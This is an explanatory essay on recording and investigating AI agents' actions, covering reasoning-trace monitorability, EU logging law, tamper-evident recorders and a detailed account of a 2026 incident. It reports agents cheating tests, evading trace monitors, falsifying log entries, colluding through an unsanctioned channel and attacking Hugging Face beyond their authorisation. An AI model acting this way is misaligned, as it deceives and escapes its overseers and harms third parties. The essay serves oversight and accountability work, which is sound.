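Traces still have some use despite these results. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without many steps of reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues expect models to reveal more about factors that require many consecutive steps. They also cite work from 2025 in which a monitor that read traces reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks. An agent would probably have to write down part of an elaborate deception, but its trace would not show that it had overlooked an account number.

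There is also good evidence that what a model writes in its trace affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment on three models, each of which normally included a particular item in over 99% of its answers. Inserting a hint into the trace lowered that rate by 73 to 92 percentage points. A statement in a trace is therefore a reasonable lead for an investigator, but the absence of a statement is weak evidence, as is silence on a cockpit recording.

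### Training can make traces less informative

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, which can change the reasoning trace as well as the answer. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating, as Ezell and colleagues note. Developers who use traces to catch misconduct might be tempted to penalise what the traces reveal, but they could then lose the evidence while the misconduct continues.

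In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. To create an extreme case, they then chose a version that often concealed its failures. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks, meaning that its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor detected 1.4% of the cheating.

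They then trained this model further, with a reward for informative traces. For each task the model produced several traces and answers, and a trace received a higher reward if its own answer was easier to predict from it than from the other traces. The reward did not depend on whether the model cheated or on what any monitor detected. Afterwards the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the model shifting towards honest solutions it could already produce. The recovery was only partial, since the monitor caught just 37.4% of the remaining cheating. Its false alarm rate on honest answers rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

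A model can also learn concealment from documents. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a customer-service model that other researchers had designed. Its training texts taught it to hide product defects, then described a monitor that read its traces and a threat to shut it down if caught. None of the texts showed disguised reasoning. The model denied a defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products, and the monitor detected 39.5% of these denials. Further training for informative traces reduced the denials to 24.5% and raised detection to 93.1%.

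Rewarding short traces, which take less compute to produce, seems to do less damage. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to reason more briefly and compared 15 combinations of model and method. In 11 of them, the traces became less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the models became less consistent. But the models still acknowledged outside influences about as often as before, except when training shortened their traces drastically.

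Jia and colleagues changed how the model learns instead of what it is rewarded for. Their methods weaken the direct link between the question and the answer during training, so the model depends more on the trace. In programming tasks, this made shortcuts such as hard-coded answers more visible in the traces.

Developers sometimes apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure does not show that the traces became less informative, but anyone who relies on a trace after an accident should know whether the developer rewarded or penalised its contents, which the customer's own log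 will not show.

A pilot who fears disciplinary action can choose to keep quiet, and a promise about how others will use the recording may change that choice. Training can make a model's traces less informative before any customer uses the model, so a customer's promise about the log comes too late to prevent this. The nearest equivalent to the pilot's protection is for the developer not to reward or penalize the model during training for what its traces contain.

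### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. One group covers systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness, marking exams and some police work. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside both groups, even though it can lose a lot of money.

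Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, the provider chooses which events to record. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The Act does not specifically mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning traces.

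The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those systems must at least record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. The last item resembles the fields that identify decision-makers in a transaction report.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. If a bank used an agent to assess loans and a software company stored the logs, the duty to keep them would depend partly on which of the two controlled them. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for much longer, ten years after they put a system on the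 market.

Six months would be ample for the forged invoice, which was discovered after three weeks, but it may be too short for a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination only after hearing about other cases a year later. The phrase "suited to the system's purpose" may require a longer period in such cases, but the company must first judge whether it does.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

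The delay gives standards bodies more time to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in late 2025. European standards bodies plan to adopt it in support of the Act. If the European Commission then officially recognises the European version, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, as Brömme (2026) notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. Until it informs the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This preserves the system as evidence but does not make up for logs the provider never kept.

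### Thirty days, zero days and a court order

Where no such law applies, contracts and company policy largely determine how long a log is kept. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. In the invoice case, a 30-day limit would leave the company about nine days after the supplier's letter arrived to ask for the provider's copy.

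Approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could also sign a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider normally stores nothing. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this, because data the provider doesn't store can't leak from it. But the customer then has the only log. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce some risks, such as misuse. They also suggest keeping logs longer when agents help with financial decisions or can use accounts to buy things, even if nobody has reported a problem.

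A court can suddenly change how long a provider keeps its logs. The *New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, but not the chats of customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but lost. Its duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, although it had to keep what it had already saved.

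Most of the people whose chats OpenAI preserved had no connection with the lawsuit. The 30-day deletion default did not protect them, because another party's claim overrode it. But the order could not recover anything OpenAI had already erased, so anyone who may need an agent's log should keep a copy before a dispute begins. In American litigation, a company that expects to be sued generally has to stop deleting relevant records.

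### Three recorders for agents

The AI Act does not require providers to make logs tamper-evident. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked the documentation of eleven widely used tools for tracing agents and found none that could show cryptographically that its stored records were unaltered. Several designs from 2026 are intended to make this possible, mostly by combining hash chains or similar structures with timestamps from outside the operator's control.

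NovaFabric stores each run in a folder that it seals with a digital signature. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and every expected call to tools connected through MCP, a common standard. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence the scenarios called for, because it did not yet record some kinds of event. Its checks detected all three forms of tampering Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

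NovaFabric can also replay a run using the model's stored responses. In the tests, only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the software did not supply the tools' recorded replies. A release in October 2026 added recorded replies for some tools, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation. NovaFabric is not designed to reconstruct the model's reasoning. It also cannot prevent someone who holds the signing key from signing a false record that no later check would detect.

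By default, the agent keeps working if NovaFabric fails. An aircraft should keep flying when its recorder breaks, but an invoice agent can usually wait, so a company might prefer to stop payments until NovaFabric works again.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a record with eight fields for every action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic checks on it and their results
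- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that delegated the task, and the authority it passed on

With these fields, an investigator could compare the proposed invoice payment with the one that went out, and trace the delegation back to the finance officer's request. The last field would also show whether the officer's authority covered new accounts, if someone had defined the limits of that authority.

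Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out reasoning traces because they differ between models and versions, may contain private or commercially sensitive information, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log them. But without the trace, an investigator is much less likely to find out whether the first subagent detected the new account number.

Tests of the recorder used mainly simulated agents. It added about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per action, so 10,000 actions would take roughly half a second longer and produce about 5 megabytes of records. Publishing a hash on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 actions. Overhead is therefore a poor reason to go without tamper-evidence, although storing full prompts and documents would take much more space.

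The tampering test altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A simple hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits but missed the change to the last event, because there was no later hash to check it against. Grouping the events into sealed batches revealed that edit too. Only the hashes published outside the system revealed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

Separate fields also made the records easier to search. In one simulated attack, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 entries, only one of them correct. A search of the relevant field found the correct entry immediately. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the questions themselves and compared their design with plain text logs rather than a mature product. Their only real data came from five programming runs, which contained 38 events in total and no delegation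 or approval.

Brömme's design has not had a comparable test. It was proposed for companies after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company using it would immediately send hashes of its most important records, such as approvals, payments and changes to access rights, to a system outside the agents' reach. It would send routine messages in batches to save money, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which events are routine. The first subagent's "payable" mark might well have been classed as routine.

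Brömme points out that an attacker who controls the recording software could also replace a message before it is hashed. Running the recorder in secure hardware could make this harder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes adding proof, backed by the hardware's manufacturer, of which platform is writing the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider something similar for the software that passes actions to the tools, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording.

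Neither measure would capture an action that bypassed the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise completeness and explicitly exclude communication between agents through other channels. Brömme suggests comparing the log with a list of expected events from an independent source. For payments, the company could use its bank statement, but no such list exists for messages that agents exchange where nobody expected them to communicate.

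## The Hugging Face incident: an investigation from agent logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that nobody had set up for them. Three outside researchers later reconstructed much of what happened from those messages and from the agents' transcripts, which recorded their actions and full reasoning traces. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third for Redwood Research. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

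OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack flawed software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on an internal server. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to trick the software that scored them. The search spread to Hugging Face, where about 700 agents took part in an attack that reached some internal data and credentials between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

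### Matching clues at two companies

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the company's analysis of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Staff could list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, but could not identify the model. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

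OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found both that account and the name of an OpenAI server. These details linked the two companies' records, as hand-off numbers do in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

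Hugging Face's log is the best check on the OpenAI material, since OpenAI neither made it nor chose what went into it. Hugging Face reported ending the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, and METR found that the agents in OpenAI's transcripts lost access at that time. Hugging Face published a longer timeline in late July, which the programmer Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. Fortune (2026) gives the company's later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Whenever the attacker sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

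Hugging Face could see this caution but not the reason for it. The transcripts contain a possible reason for at least one agent, which wrote that rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines would pose huge ethical risks, but still went on using the stolen credentials.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed on seven questions with the company: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test encouraged the behaviour.

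OpenAI also set the period the researchers could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first improvised messages between agents, which date from May, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The researchers were not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own staff as well. They therefore could not re-run that model's agents under different conditions, such as with a task that was possible, to see whether the agents would still have joined the attack.

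### Testing the transcripts against the messages

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message data, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They found three, and a closer search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI's own test on a larger sample suggested that the selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

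OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers repeated their test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, and could not explain the last one. METR concludes that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, though 93 successes in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true share from about 86% to 97%. Most of the missing activity seems to be missing because transcripts end too early or because resets returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history.

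The test worked because there were two records of the same events. A message with no matching transcript showed that a transcript was missing, much as an unmatched hand-off number shows that a broker's report is missing. With the 285 transcripts alone, the researchers would have had little way of knowing how much was missing. The test would still miss an agent that communicated only through some other channel, because OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for agents that used the main board, and the sampled messages came from the same board. The researchers found traces of such channels and believe they carried a small share of the traffic.

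The larger set changed the findings. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had given work to many others.

### Estimating the time of each action

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them within the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If entries i and j have known times tᵢ and tⱼ, the estimate for an entry k between them is

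tᵢ + (tⱼ − tᵢ) × (k − i) / (j − i)

For example, if entry 200 happened at 14:00 and entry 260 at 14:10, the formula puts entry 215 at 14:02:30. It assumes that every entry took equally long, so a single slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To check the method, the researchers hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the check mostly covers the stretches where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

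Errors of that size hardly affect an account of several days, but they can obscure the order of events that happened minutes apart. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned others to stop a risky experiment they were running on themselves. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The experiment probably shut some of them down. If the times are wrong by even two or three minutes, some may have stopped after the warning, and perhaps because of it.

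Messages and their replies establish the order of events more firmly, as linked trade reports do. But storing a timestamp with each action would have taken almost no effort and made most of this work unnecessary.

### Records within the agents' reach

OpenAI copied the message data on 20 July, and the researchers worked from that copy. A week earlier, the agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the messages, and by 19 July they had even wider control. They could have deleted or rewritten messages before the copy was made. In the transcripts, the researchers saw agents try to do this, but none succeeded. They had no transcripts from 19 July, when it would have been easiest. METR considers serious alteration unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but cannot rule it out. Even a careful custody record would not settle the question if it began on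 20 July, because it would not cover the days before the copy was made.

Agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, though the researchers found only small and obvious tests. A hash chain would have sealed these false entries along with the true ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received. This matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring, because a monitor that reads a falsified entry will judge the wrong action.

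It was also hard to tell which agent wrote each message, because the agents chose their own names and nothing stopped one from signing as another. Only 19 agents published cryptographic keys that others could use to check their signatures, all on the morning of 13 July, when most of the attack was over. Those agents signed 429 messages by the end of that day. For nearly all other messages, the researchers had to identify the author by tracing the message to a transcript.

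### More text than people can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to nearly a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The researchers had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

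These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers were slow to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too harsh.

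GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but METR admits they might not have noticed. The risk is greater for findings that are harder to check. A person can open the transcript to confirm that an attacker wrote a certain sentence, but it is harder to confirm the searches' finding that the attackers hardly ever tried to deceive humans. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether.

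Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used a different model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The METR team had the same trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. An investigator who depends on a commercial model may therefore need the provider's help to read the evidence. At OpenAI, having another developer's model reread some transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share them with that model.

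### What the reasoning traces added

The traces often showed what the agents believed they were authorised to do, which Hugging Face's log could not. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Many recognised that it was out of bounds and joined in anyway, sometimes reasoning that others were already doing it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

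Some agents acted on instructions from other agents. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator was itself an agent under test, and OpenAI had not authorized it to direct anyone. A log could record every step of such a chain without leading to a person who had approved the work.

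OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. METR's analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. Asked to choose a main motive for each agent, the analysis agents chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the motives often overlapped.

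Most of the agents had both motives, so the two accounts are closer than they seem. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent from trying to fool the scorer. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

### Who controlled the findings

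OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the rest are paraphrased or omitted. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

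Critics called the investigation too small and too narrow, and some denied that it was meaningfully independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. These critics thought the company was getting credit for an independent inquiry without undergoing one. Some wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, by law if necessary.

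METR concedes part of this. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. In its defence, METR points out that OpenAI brought researchers in while the company's own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and twice invited them back for more work.

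The dispute over the transcripts gives some support to each side. On 3 August the researchers asked for a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, on the understanding that the report would describe the gap, but supplied a much fuller set less than two weeks later. A company that wanted to hide the incident would probably not have done that. But the researchers could only ask, and if OpenAI had refused, they would have published a report based on about 30% of the activity. The redactions left in the finding about falsified entries, which was awkward for OpenAI. The limits on scope seem to me a more serious problem than the redactions, because readers can allow for a marked redaction but cannot tell what the excluded questions would have revealed.

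OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, and covered some of what the researchers could not. It traces the improvised messages back to training runs in May and describes two missed warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and to agents that were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and preserved its storage, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. People had looked at some of the evidence, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant.

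OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, and the system was outside the researchers' scope. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate key findings. METR did not check OpenAI's report and had not seen it before publication. The two reports agree on the main events of the attack, but both rely on OpenAI's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with Hugging Face's log.

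### From single visits to embedded assessors

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked AI companies in late July, just before the first visit, to track incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, inquiries into the worst ones. The table compares this proposal with what the researchers had at OpenAI.

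| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one message board, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Take weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The search of training data may be the most important omission. Investigators can see from transcripts that an agent tried a forbidden shortcut, but they need the training record to learn whether the developer had been rewarding such shortcuts. OpenAI looked into this itself and found that it had rewarded them in some cases.

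Outsiders had seen companies' internal models before. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to outside assessors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. The Decoder notes that the report documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. The terms of publication varied. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In August, OpenAI could cut confidential details but had no general right to approve the text.

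Both companies later offered longer-lasting access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

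OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor who is already inside a company when something goes wrong can ask for the logs before anyone deletes them, and may know which other records to compare them with. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so an investigation of an incident outside that scope could still begin with a negotiation over which questions to ask.

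## Which features of the precedents hold for AI agents

METR's researchers had to ask OpenAI for evidence that an air accident investigator could have demanded. Engineers had proposed recorders for robots and AI systems years earlier, and some had warned that a recorder would achieve little without trusted investigators.

### Earlier proposals for black boxes

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, storing sensor readings and the machine's internal state. It argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without a recorder.

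*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Each recorder must contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. But apart from times, record sizes and checksums, all the data on the robot's operation are optional, including its decisions and the reasons for them. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft exactly and produce a log that could not be used to explain what the robot did. The checksums would reveal accidental damage but not a competent forgery, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic hash.

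The same research project tested its recorder in mock accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a powered frame worn on the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorder's data.

In 2021 Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, extended the proposal to automated systems in general. The group of 20 specialists, which included a former chairman of the NTSB, wanted independent auditors to check that companies assess risks in advance, keep an audit trail and follow local rules. They noted that trading firms already record every trade but may need to record more about how machines contributed to trading decisions. They also wanted standard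 procedures for investigating accidents and trusted agencies to conduct the investigations.

Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports that the group expected insurers, courts and customers to put pressure on companies, and did not call for government mandates. Aviation is an awkward precedent for that approach because governments require airlines to carry recorders.

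### Five premises

The case for modelling agent logs on the older records depends on five premises:

1. The recorder is outside the control of whatever it records.
2. The record contains enough to reconstruct the behaviour.
3. Everyone involved uses compatible identifiers, formats and clocks.
4. Somebody has the power and the duty to obtain the record and read it.
5. The record leads to a person who can answer for the act.

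If all five hold, a log should let someone explain a harm and identify who is accountable for it. None of the older records meets all five. A flight recorder captures an aircraft's behaviour in detail and goes to an investigator with legal powers, but its designers did not intend it to identify who was at fault. Market regulators receive reports with shared order numbers and the names of decision-makers, but the firms they supervise write those reports.

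### A recorder the agent cannot change

A pilot can sometimes stop a cockpit recorder by cutting its power, but cannot rewrite what it has already stored. An agent with enough access to its own log could stop the logging and also rewrite earlier entries. METR found false entries in over 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

An agent able to take over a company's servers could also reach a recorder on the same network, but the company can make this much harder. It can run the recording software on a separate machine, under an account whose password the agent never handles, and write the log to storage that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The agent would then have to break into a second system, and that system might log its early attempts.

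Agents often need to read their own logs, because a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once. In their draft standard, Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot's recorder would no longer be passive if the robot consulted it to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" The simplest solution for an agent is to let it read a copy of the log.

If a company stops payments whenever the recorder fails, the recorder also becomes less passive. The company gets a complete record of its payments, but anyone who can crash the recorder can halt them.

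The recorder can be kept out of the agent's control, but only partly out of the company's. An airline owns its flight recorders, but others design and certify them, and investigators take them away after an accident. If a company sent hashes of its agent logs to an outside auditor, it could no longer rewrite old entries undetected, but it would still choose which events the software records.

### Running the agent again

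An agent log can be more exact than a flight recording in one respect, because it can contain every character of the model's input and output, whereas a flight recorder samples each sensor at intervals.

Investigators may also be able to rerun the agent with one thing changed. They can't repeat a crashed aircraft's flight, although simulators and ground tests, such as the one on the Comet fuselage, come close. To make reruns possible, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the random seed. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. The seed determines which random numbers it uses.

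Even with the same seed, the output may differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. On a shared server, the order of additions can depend on how many other customers' requests the computer is handling. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random selection switched off and got 80 different answers. After they changed the software to keep the additions in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

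Most commercial services do not work that way, so an investigator needs many runs. If an agent makes a certain mistake with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in 100 runs and 95% in 300. A hundred runs without the mistake would therefore be poor evidence that the agent could not have made it.

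Repeated runs are better for testing what makes a mistake more likely. Suppose the first subagent marks the forged invoice as payable in 60 of 200 runs (30%) with the officer's deadline and in 20 of 200 (10%) without it. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used, the deadline accounts for at least (30 − 10) / 30, or about two-thirds, of the wrong decisions made under it. That would be a good reason to stop giving the agent deadlines, but it would not prove that the deadline caused this particular payment, because the subagent sometimes makes the same mistake without one.

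A rerun also repeats only part of the original events. Once the agent does something different, such as emailing the supplier to ask about the new account, the log contains no reply to give it, and the investigators have to invent one. The model might then detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list this kind of awareness among the problems evaluators need to solve, in an international agenda for AI safety research. Investigators can reduce the risk by using the original text for as long as possible.

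None of this is possible if the model is no longer available. Providers regularly retire models, and METR's researchers could not run the main model in the Hugging Face incident even though it still existed. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not give outside investigators a right to use them. A company that uses a model with publicly available weights can keep its own copy.

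According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. If the agency kept those copies and could share them with investigators, a model's withdrawal would hinder an investigation less. But the requirement might not cover a model like the one OpenAI did not intend to release.

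### Shared numbers without a market regulator

The Consolidated Audit Trail took 12 years to become fully operational after the SEC ordered it, even though the SEC already regulated every exchange and broker involved. Companies that use AI agents have no single regulator to impose a common log format.

Software companies sometimes agree on formats voluntarily. Since 2020, a web standard called Trace Context has let services attach an identifier to a request and pass it on, so engineers can follow the request through many systems. Companies adopt such standards because they make faults easier to find. They have less reason to do so when a fault may be expensive and the identifier would help prove who was responsible. The standard also lets a company replace an incoming identifier with a new one, for example to protect security.

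Banks already provide much of what is needed to link payments to agent logs. A payer can attach a reference of their choice to a European bank transfer, and the banks must pass it on unchanged. If the company in the forged invoice case used the number of the subagent's assignment as the reference, the bank would hold a link to the agent log in records the company could not edit. Emails and deleted files have no equivalent record.

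Identifying an unfamiliar agent is harder, as Hugging Face discovered. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but say practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. An agent attacking a company can't be trusted to identify itself, so the identifier would have to come from something the agent doesn't control, such as its provider's network.

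Clocks are a smaller problem, because ordinary servers already synchronise over the internet closely enough for most agent investigations. When METR's researchers had to estimate times, it was because the transcripts did not include them. As a simple safeguard, the draft robot standard has the recorder store the robot's time alongside its own, so a reader can see how far the two clocks have drifted apart.

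### Who can demand the log

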